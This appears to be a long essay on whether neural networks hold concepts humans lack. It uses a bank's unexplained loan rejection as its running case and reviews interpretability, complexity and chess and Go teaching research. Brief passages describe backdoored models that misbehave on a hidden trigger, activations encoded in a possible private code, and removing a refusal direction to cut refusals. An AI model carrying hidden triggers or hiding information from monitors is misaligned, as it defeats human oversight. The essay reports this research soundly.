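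People describe properties in finite texts. Every finite text could go on one endless numbered list, shortest first, but no such list could describe every property. Given any numbered list of descriptions, we can match each one with a different state and define a new property that includes a state exactly when the matching description leaves it out. The new property differs from every description on at least one state, so none of them describes it. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it means that some properties of the idealised network have no finite description in English, mathematics or computer code.

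The same proof works for an idealised thermometer, whose state is a single number with infinitely many decimal places, but nobody would conclude that thermometers use concepts people lack. So the argument also requires a reason to think that the network *uses* the indescribable properties. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary and represent nothing, and leave it to experiments to find which ones a trained model uses. There is also a reason to think it uses none of the indescribable ones. Everything a real network computes follows from a finite list of stored weights, so a finite text can describe any distinction the network makes by giving the weights and the place in the network where the distinction appears.

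They also point out that physical networks store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite. A network of ten units that are each either on or off would have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, as many as there are rules for ten yes/no questions. A list of the states that have a given property would describe it. For real networks, then, Pierucci and colleagues claim only that some descriptions would be too long to be practical.

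### The rules that training selects

Both counts include every possible rule, but the bank's network didn't draw its rule at random. Research reviewed in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) suggests that networks favour simple rules for yes/no inputs, although the preference disappears when researchers set them up in an extreme, "chaotic" way. One explanation for why this preference helps, described in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), is that real data tend to have a simple structure, so a network that favours simple rules does well on cases it hasn't seen.

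The size of a network also limits how complicated its rule can be. Suppose a network takes forty yes/no facts as input and has a million weights of 16 binary digits each. In the same 10,000-word vocabulary, writing out the weights would take about 1.2 million words, or roughly two copies of *War and Peace*, whereas most rules for forty facts would take about 83 billion. The network's rule is therefore extremely simple compared with most such rules, but it could still be far too long for a person to read.

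Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, avoid the appeal to arbitrary rules by looking at models that perform well. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model is good at it, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed program could use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out some small terms, their result for a given input is:

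*the model's surprise at the right output + the length of the explanation ≥ the complexity of the right output*

Surprise is low when the model gave the right output a high probability. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation could reconstruct the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right output, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. If the explanation and the code were both short, together they would be a short description of the output, which would contradict its high complexity. The theorem also covers explanations that are long but repetitive, since a repetitive text can be compressed into a short one.

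This is a serious limit for systems that write essays or generate pictures, but it hardly affects the bank. A loan decision is one of two words, and a tiny program can print either, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero. Under this definition, "the network rejects this application" counts as a completely faithful explanation of the woman's case, because a program could calculate the network's output from it. She would say it just repeats the decision. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem extends to a network's internal values if those are treated as part of the output. The limit might then matter, but only to someone who wanted all those values explained.

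They also acknowledge that their measure of complexity is practically impossible to calculate, so nobody can check how large it is for a real task. Their evidence that tasks such as writing are complex is that no system generated text well enough before large language models. They consider only completely faithful explanations, and they advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

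### How hard it is to find a short reason

A short explanation might exist but take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for several kinds of explanation. One is a sufficient reason, a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. In the paper's example, a journal rejects a submission, regardless of its content, because it is over ten pages long and in type smaller than 11 points. The person affected by a decision would presumably want the smallest sufficient reason, with no irrelevant facts in it.

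How hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision depends on the model. A perceptron adds up the facts, each multiplied by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. A program can rank the facts by how strongly they favour the decision, then add them in that order until no change to the rest could reverse it. For a decision tree, which asks a series of questions, the problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed reason is sufficient, but nobody knows a method that always finds the smallest one quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

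For a neural network with several layers, even checking a proposed reason is hard, because the checker may have to rule out every combination of the remaining facts. This check is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in ensembles, which combine the votes of many simple models.

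| Type of model | Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Finding the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete |
| Neural network with several layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ensemble of trees or of weighted sums | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In later work, Bassan and colleagues show that explanation becomes hard when a model combines just two weighted sums, while several kinds of explanation can still be computed quickly for an ensemble with only a few trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers a less demanding goal, which is to find a reason that may not be the smallest but has no fact that could be dropped. It proves that, for neural networks and ensembles of trees, no fast method can always find even one such reason unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. The proof covers reasons that have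 to hold only for a sample of data.

These results are about the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. With eleven yes/no questions, a computer could find the smallest sufficient reason by trying every possibility, which takes at most 177,147 runs of the network. With the hundred facts in Yampolskiy's mortgage example, if each were yes/no, the same method would take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ runs. The theorems imply only that no known method is fast on every network, so a better method might still work well on the bank's particular network.

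A sufficient reason also always exists, since the applicant's complete file is one, but sometimes there is no smaller one. Suppose a network rejects anyone who answers yes to an odd number of questions. Changing any single answer would reverse the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the whole file. Yet the rule is easy to understand and fits in one sentence, so someone who looked only for sufficient reasons would wrongly conclude that the decision had no simple explanation.

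### Where this leaves the bank's premises

None of these theorems supports premises 1 or 2. Those premises are about one particular network, namely whether its decision depended on a distinction inside it and whether any human concept matches that distinction. The theorems don't refer to human concepts. They don't establish premise 3 either, because length alone doesn't make something impossible to learn with unlimited time. Cartwright, a researcher at Oxford University, predicts in an essay for the OECD that putting what an AI system has learned into human terms may produce dense reasoning even when each part is clear. The applicant would then be like the child who knew every chess move but couldn't follow the checkmate.

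No theorem discussed here proves the writer George Dyson's claim, quoted in the same essay, that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Suzuki and Wang's result comes closest, but it shows only that a good model on a complex task can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

Premise 4, that no account without the distinction would be both true and useful, has some support if an account must predict the network's output for every possible applicant. But an explanation can be incomplete and still true. "The network rejects everyone with three missed payments and no savings" makes no prediction about other applicants, so it can be true despite Rao's theorem. In Yampolskiy's mortgage example, the lender can truthfully say that two facts mattered most, provided it doesn't claim that the other 98 had no effect. If those two facts form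 a sufficient reason, the other 98 couldn't have reversed the decision. Whether such a statement is useful depends on what the applicant needs it for.

No theorem can settle what the bank owes the applicant (premise 5), but the complexity results make it harder for the bank to claim that the difficulty of explaining its decisions is unavoidable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) urges caution about drawing practical conclusions from such results, but still finds that the choice of model greatly affects whether an operator can generate explanations at scale. It also finds that decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, are much harder to explain than decision trees even though they look simpler, so a bank can't judge by appearances which models will be easy to explain. If the bank used a single weighted sum, it could find the smallest sufficient reason for every rejection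 almost at once. If it chose a neural network because the network predicts defaults better, it accepted that its decisions would be harder to explain.

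## Evidence from inside trained models

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about what happens inside a network, so researchers can test them by examining trained networks. Most of this research is on language models, but similar methods would work on the bank's network.

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. These numbers are the network's activations for that input.

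### How researchers look

A probe is a small program meant to predict a chosen property from the activations. To find out whether the bank's network registers job security, an engineer could label some past applicants as secure or insecure, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the probe does well on new applicants, the activations contain information about job security. But a probe can only detect a property that somebody has already thought of and labelled.

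A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few for each input. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Neither tool shows that the model uses what the tool has found. Showing that requires an intervention, such as strengthening, weakening or removing a pattern while the model runs. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Arditi and co-workers, who found a pattern linked to refusing requests. Language models refused much less when the researchers removed the pattern and more when they added it. To show why intervention is necessary, Pierucci and colleagues also cite Menon and others, whose sparse autoencoders found some features that matched recognisable properties of the input but had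 little effect on the model's later computation.

Experiments like Arditi's show that trained models draw distinctions and act on them, so premise 1 describes something that happens. The bank would still have to run such a test on its own network. These experiments don't support premise 2, because refusal is a familiar concept.

### Why the known features look familiar

Researchers have found many other human concepts inside language models, including grammatical number, place, time, sentiment and flattery. A network can organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet nearly everything researchers report finding is something they could already name. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the puzzle attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why nobody had met any aliens in such a vast universe.

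The explanation may be the bias that Pierucci and colleagues see in the search methods, most of which start from a human label. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers commonly judge their results by whether people can give the features coherent names. The success of these tools therefore doesn't show that people could name whatever else a model represents.

A biased sample leaves the question open, but there is another reason to expect a large overlap between human concepts and a model's. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so human categories are among the most useful patterns for them to learn. This reason is weaker for the bank's network, which learned from payment records and defaults. Its inputs are still human categories such as income and debt, but its training didn't reward it for combining them as a loan officer would.

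### Pointing to a distinction without naming it

To avoid the bias, Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers start by designating structures inside the model and leave the question of meaning until later. A candidate for a xeno-representation should meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of inputs.
2. Changing the structure changes what the model computes or does.
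3. Attempts to say what the structure means give weak or shifting answers, while the structure itself stays stable.

Suppose the bank's engineers find a pattern that is active for the applicant and for about one in thirty other people. When they suppress it, the network accepts most of these people. When they suppress a random pattern of the same strength, almost nothing changes. Five analysts read the files and give five different descriptions of the pattern, none of which predicts who else will activate it. The pattern would then be a good candidate for a concept people lack, provided the engineers confirmed the effect on fresh files, because anyone who searches through thousands of patterns will find a few that look striking by luck.

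The third criterion depends on the methods of description available at the time, so a pattern that meets it now could fail it later if an analyst finds the right description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. Even a confirmed xeno-representation would therefore support premise 2 only provisionally.

Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments of its own. Its examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, and some fit the definition better than others. One, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a letter. The paper says that people could describe this completely, so it isn't strictly a xeno-representation. A more interesting example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, and an exception that changes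 the meaning of a legal rule. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all three, but the model might be tracking something more exact. If so, people could start from that nearby concept and might learn the exact one from enough examples.

As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have reported a confirmed xeno-representation. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the term dates only from 2026 and someone may have described one under another name.

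The paper's closest real precedents come from research on smell. Researchers trained a network to map molecules so that similar-smelling ones lie close together. The map also predicts how distantly related animal species respond to the same molecules. The researchers could test and use it without first naming its dimensions. But people can smell most of what it describes, so they may lack vocabulary rather than concepts.

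### What an unlabelled feature might be

A feature that nobody can name may be noise. It may also be an artefact of the tool, since Menon's results depended heavily on how the researchers set up and trained their sparse autoencoders. A tool might split one familiar concept into several pieces that make no sense separately. The first two criteria help rule out both, because noise shouldn't reappear reliably and an artefact should have little specific effect on behaviour.

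Researchers who can't interpret a feature can't rule out that it has an ordinary meaning nobody has worked out yet. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes puzzling behaviour that turned out to have an ordinary cause. An early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Its activations suggested that it had decided, on very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An operator who had said before this discovery that no explanation was possible would have been wrong.

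### Turning activations into text

The tool that helped with the Russian answers, a natural language autoencoder, also gives a rough measure of how much of a model's activity words can capture. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in a few hundred words at most. The other produces an approximation of the activation from that description alone. Anthropic, which developed the method, explains that nobody can check the description directly because nobody knows in advance what the activation encodes. How closely the approximation matches the original activation serves as an indirect check.

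Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result as follows:

*variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)*

A score of 0 means the description didn't help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the describer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, and the scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

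The two copies could have developed a private code that only looked like English. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. Editing a description could also change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model, which then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

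We can't conclude that people have concepts for 60–80% of what the model represents, because the copy that rebuilds the activation can recover distinctions that the description never mentions. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, and the copy is a large part of the original model, so it can use a quotation to recompute some of the original activation. The descriptions also contain many false details. One might name a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust recurring themes more than specific claims.

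The score was still rising slowly with more training, so some of the missing 20–40% reflects unfinished training, and some may reflect the limit on length. The gap does not consist of alien concepts either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", and they mention models secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even though other tools can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase that a person would understand immediately if told.

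### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure something narrower. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculate which pattern of activation makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text. They average the effect over a thousand sample texts so the pattern reflects a general tendency to produce the word. The "J-space" contains every activation pattern that can be made by combining a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

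The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had an outsized influence on what the model said. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that item with the representation of another. In a second experiment, the model had to work out an unstated step, as in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. The researchers then split each representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space and swapped each separately.

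| Task | Share of the representation's variance inside the J-space | Success when swapping the inside part | Success when swapping the outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item it has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with an unstated step | About 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

A swap counted as successful in the first task if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and in the second only if the new answer was the most likely. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space activity fixed, swapping the outside part almost never worked in the first task and worked 6% of the time in the second.

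The 10% figure is consistent with the 60–80% from natural language autoencoders, because the J-space covers only what the model is ready to say in single words, whereas an autoencoder can use several paragraphs to describe an activation from outside. Neither figure measures how much people could understand. In the naming experiment, about 93% of the variance lay outside the J-space even though every item had an ordinary name. Most of a model's representation of a familiar concept can therefore lie outside what it is ready to put into words.

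Much of what lies outside the J-space also seems mundane. Gurnee and colleagues found that features there mostly handle low-level grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking line length. When the model continues a text with fixed-width lines, it has to keep track of how many characters it has used, yet no numbers appear in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but didn't change where the model broke its lines. The count affects the model's behaviour without entering the J-space, but people can easily understand what a character count is.

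The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this to the human brain, which handles posture and much of grammar without awareness. Their essay appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on a different model.

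A network that only scores loans has no vocabulary, so it has no J-space. It couldn't state even a reason people readily understand, such as "three missed payments." A system's inability to state its reason is therefore no evidence that people lack the concept. Whether to believe a system that does state a reason is a separate problem.

### Chess concepts that fade

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examine a chess network with 270 million weights and 18 layers. The network plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They used probes to look for six human concepts in it, including the knight outpost (a square from which enemy pawns can't drive a knight away) and control of the centre.

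In layers 2 to 5, Lomasov and colleagues' best type of probe recognised well-defined concepts about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. Guessing would score 50% if half the positions showed the concept. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that this reflects a conflict between playing well and thinking like a person.

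The measurements show that the human concepts become harder to find, but not that other concepts replace them. Layer 15 is close to the end of the network, where it has to choose a move, so the network might be discarding information it has finished using. Gurnee and colleagues saw something comparable in language models, whose last few layers switch from representing intermediate ideas to predicting the next word. Lomasov and colleagues also didn't alter the deeper representations to see how play changed, so their study doesn't meet the second criterion for a xeno-representation. They examined only one network, so other chess programs may differ.

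Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, which they take as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They put the drop at 10–20%, but their detailed results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. If they are right, a concept that looks strange may partly be a familiar one that the network has learned badly. The bank would face the same question if its network's concept of a steady income stopped matching the loan officers' concept for unusual applicants.

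### Image patterns that people overlook

A better candidate for a distinction that networks use and people lack comes from older research on images. A change to a photograph of a dog can be too small for people to notice and still make a network classify it as a cat. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the network was often responding to real patterns in the images, whereas many researchers had regarded such mistakes as malfunctions.

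Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs that altered how a network classified them, then gave each photograph the network's new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where it did much better than chance. The faint patterns that led the first network to classify the dog as a cat must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them. The researchers called these patterns non-robust features, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

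Later work narrowed the claim. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some of these mistakes do not come from useful features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that had not learned from labelled images. The alterations can also affect people's judgements. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that when people saw two altered copies of a picture and had to say which looked more like a cat, they chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

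Non-robust features come close to meeting all three criteria. Researchers can reliably produce them and show that they change a network's decisions, but nobody has a good description of what most of them look like. This is partly due to the limits of human eyesight, which instruments can help overcome, as they do with ultraviolet light. Eyesight isn't an obstacle with the bank's data, since anyone can read a payment record. But the bank's network could still rely on many weak patterns spread across hundreds of entries, each a real but slight sign of default. If the applicant received a full list of these patterns, the remaining gap might be one of complexity rather than concepts.

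### When different models agree

An image altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately, which suggests that the networks have learned some of the same patterns. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues make the much broader claim that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If people's concepts also reflect that reality, the concepts of advanced models might seem likely to become more familiar over time.

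The evidence for such broad agreement is weaker than it first appeared. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that much of the agreement disappeared once they corrected the similarity measures for model size. The models still agreed about which things are neighbours. For example, two models may arrange animals quite differently overall and still both place wolves next to dogs. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and it is currently better supported than the claim of broad agreement.

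Even complete agreement between models wouldn't show that people could understand them because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two systems could arrive at the same distinction without any human concept matching it. A separate hypothesis holds that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If so, agreement would be some evidence that a feature is familiar to people, but a match with brain activity wouldn't guarantee that a person could put the feature into words or reason with it.

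Agreement between networks is more useful for ruling out noise. If several banks trained their networks separately and all the networks grouped this applicant with the same people, the grouping would probably reflect something in the data rather than an accident of one network's training. But a distinction found in only one network might be very easy to explain. For example, a quirk in the bank's old files might have led the network to reject applications submitted on a Tuesday.

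## Experiments that teach machine concepts to people

Studies of trained networks can show which distinctions a model draws, but not whether people could learn them. Premise 3 of the bank's argument is that people could not learn the deciding distinction. Researchers can test such a claim by finding a distinction that people lack and trying to teach it. Board games suit this experiment because programs have played chess and Go better than any person for years, and anyone can check whether a pupil's move matches the program's.

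### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nonetheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; the journal version of their 2023 study) looked for the concepts that people don't have.

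They represent a concept as a list of multipliers, one for each unit in a layer of the network. Every chess position then gets a score for how strongly it shows the concept:

*score = (multiplier 1 × activation of unit 1) + (multiplier 2 × activation of unit 2) + …*

To find the multipliers, Schut and colleagues used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, in which it works through possible continuations of the game and settles on one. They compared this preferred continuation with a clearly worse one and looked for multipliers that gave the preferred one a higher score at every step, or a lower score where AlphaZero's plan was to prevent something. Many lists of multipliers could meet these conditions, so a computer chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most multipliers to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve reliably.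 The resulting concept involves few units and might be the reason for AlphaZero's plan. They acknowledge that the method misses any concept that a simple sum can't represent.

Before searching for concepts, the researchers checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games lacked. They fed positions from both through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, grandmasters' games gave 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's gave 8,269. In layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The positions themselves were about equally varied, so the difference arose inside the network. The extra directions show only that AlphaZero's games produce network states that human games don't, because a direction is not itself a concept.

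### Two filters

To favour difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The search still produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and ones that applied to only a single position. They then tested whether a candidate could be taught to another network.

For each candidate concept, the researchers collected positions that showed it and chose a pupil from the versions of AlphaZero saved during training. The pupil had to have learned chess but not the concept, so they took the latest version whose first choice of move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the pupil on some of the positions and tested it on others. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 rounds of this training brought the pupil to a level that AlphaZero would have needed between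 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing a pupil. Many candidates probably dropped out because every saved version already played the relevant positions too much like the finished program. That would make these candidates early or easy ideas rather than unteachable ones, but the paper doesn't break down the reasons. Nobody tried to teach the discarded candidates to a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn them.

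The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept out of the directions found in human games, then out of those found in AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

*novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games*

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every thousand original candidates would pass both filters.

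The novelty score is only indirect evidence about premise 2, the claim that no human concept matches the machine's, because it measures what grandmasters have played, as represented in AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster could know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four champions

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

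| Grandmaster | Concepts | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last grandmaster's final score is slightly uncertain, but not by enough to matter. The 2025 paper reports 7 of 15 but gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the 2023 version.

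All four grandmasters improved, but almost half of the total gain of 11 puzzles came from the first. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average, of 0.12. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but the counts don't seem to allow such a small error. Whole-number changes with eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total of 11 must have a standard error of at least about 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

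### What else could have raised the scores

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases, so the last set was not easier by design. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could well have been easier by chance. The grandmasters also worked at home, where conditions are less controlled than in a laboratory.

A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues accept that the second phase may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. Someone who had just seen a dozen surprising solutions might reject the natural move in the next puzzle and do better without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level always look for unobvious ideas and so are harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster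 was presumably looking for unobvious ideas from the start too, and still went from no correct answers to five.

The researchers did have a suitable comparison when they taught networks. They trained some networks on positions that showed the concept and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the first group learned the concept faster. But the first group also improved more on random positions, so even for a network, training on one concept improved play in general. To separate learning the concept from general improvement in people, researchers would have to teach one group of grandmasters with concept puzzles and another with equally surprising moves that had nothing in common. There may be too few world champions for that experiment, but other strong players could take part.

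### Whether the right move shows the right concept

In this study, the correct move was the one AlphaZero chose. Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so a match doesn't prove that a grandmaster and AlphaZero share a concept. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat by marking an answer wrong if the player chose the right move but gave incorrect reasoning for it, as they explain in the 2023 version.

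One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

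Chess players have long provoked weaknesses and sometimes sacrificed queens. According to Schut and colleagues, what is new is how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it applies them. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and described one of the plans as "useful" but "not natural". Concepts built like this one support the view that much of the machine knowledge people lack is made from familiar parts.

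The researchers can't say exactly what the concept is, and they acknowledge that it may not be clear what its example positions have in common. So if the grandmaster did learn the concept, he or she did so before anyone could define it. The researchers suggest starting by mapping its links to known concepts, such as its link to "space", the amount of the board that a player controls.

People learn many concepts from examples. A loan officer may recognise a weak business plan long before she can explain how she knows. By the definition used so far, she has the concept even if she can't put it into words. So a successful lesson can refute premise 3 without giving the bank an explanation to send to an applicant who wants to know why it rejected her.

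A researcher could better test whether a grandmaster has learned AlphaZero's concept by moving a single pawn and asking whether AlphaZero would still make the same plan, or by asking for a new position in which the concept applies. Someone who had only learned to distrust natural moves would fail both tests. Schut and colleagues propose something similar for later work, in which players would try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. They also think the grandmasters might have reached deeper insights if their time had not been limited.

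The five concepts on which scores didn't improve are therefore weak evidence for premise 3. Each result depends on at most eight puzzles and one teaching method, which used only examples. Schut and colleagues also chose world champions because they were the players most likely to find the concepts just within reach. An average club player would probably learn nothing from the same puzzles, but that wouldn't make the concepts alien, meaning that no one could learn them.

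### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

The experience of Go players involves far more people and several years of study, though it can't show which concept anybody learned. It began with the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which was higher than was conventional. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The move baffled commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

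That estimate is about what people would have done in 2016, not what they could learn to do. No one has shown that a single concept lay behind the move, either. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people hadn't thought of. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo chose its moves by combining neural networks with search, so the move may have come partly from a long calculation.

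After the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, he said that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong about Go, and that perhaps nobody had touched the edge of its truth. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him and adds that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. Some of the earlier program's apparently superhuman knowledge may therefore have been wrong too, in which case people were right not to learn it.

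Players could study with comparable programs from early 2017, when a free one came out. *Computers and chess masters* reviews a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of individual decisions in Go had been fairly stable until then. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

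Other things might have changed in those years, but Shin and colleagues found a natural comparison group. Players in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs, and their decisions did not improve significantly, while those of their peers did. The comparison isn't perfect, because army life differs from civilian life in other ways, but it partly supplies what the chess experiment lacked, a group of skilled players who didn't learn from the machine.

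It is less clear whether the players learned concepts or memorised moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's choices matched the human moves more often over time, with a steep increase after 2017. That increase would happen even if players only copied the program's openings.

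Some evidence suggests that players did more than copy the programs. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that after the new programs arrived, the more novel a decision was, the better it tended to be. *Computers and chess masters* takes this as a sign that players devised strategies nobody had explored before. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also reports a remarkable increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021. But a move copied from a program would also count as novel if no person had played it before. The decisive evidence would be good play in the program's style in positions that players could not have studied, such as those deep in the middle of a game.

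People have not learned everything the programs could teach. *Opening strategies in the game of go* puts AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and notes that no human has passed 3,900. With a gap that large, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Some of the gap could be due to concepts that people still lack, and some to the amount a computer can calculate, which can't be taught, but the rating can't separate the two.

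### Coining words for machine concepts

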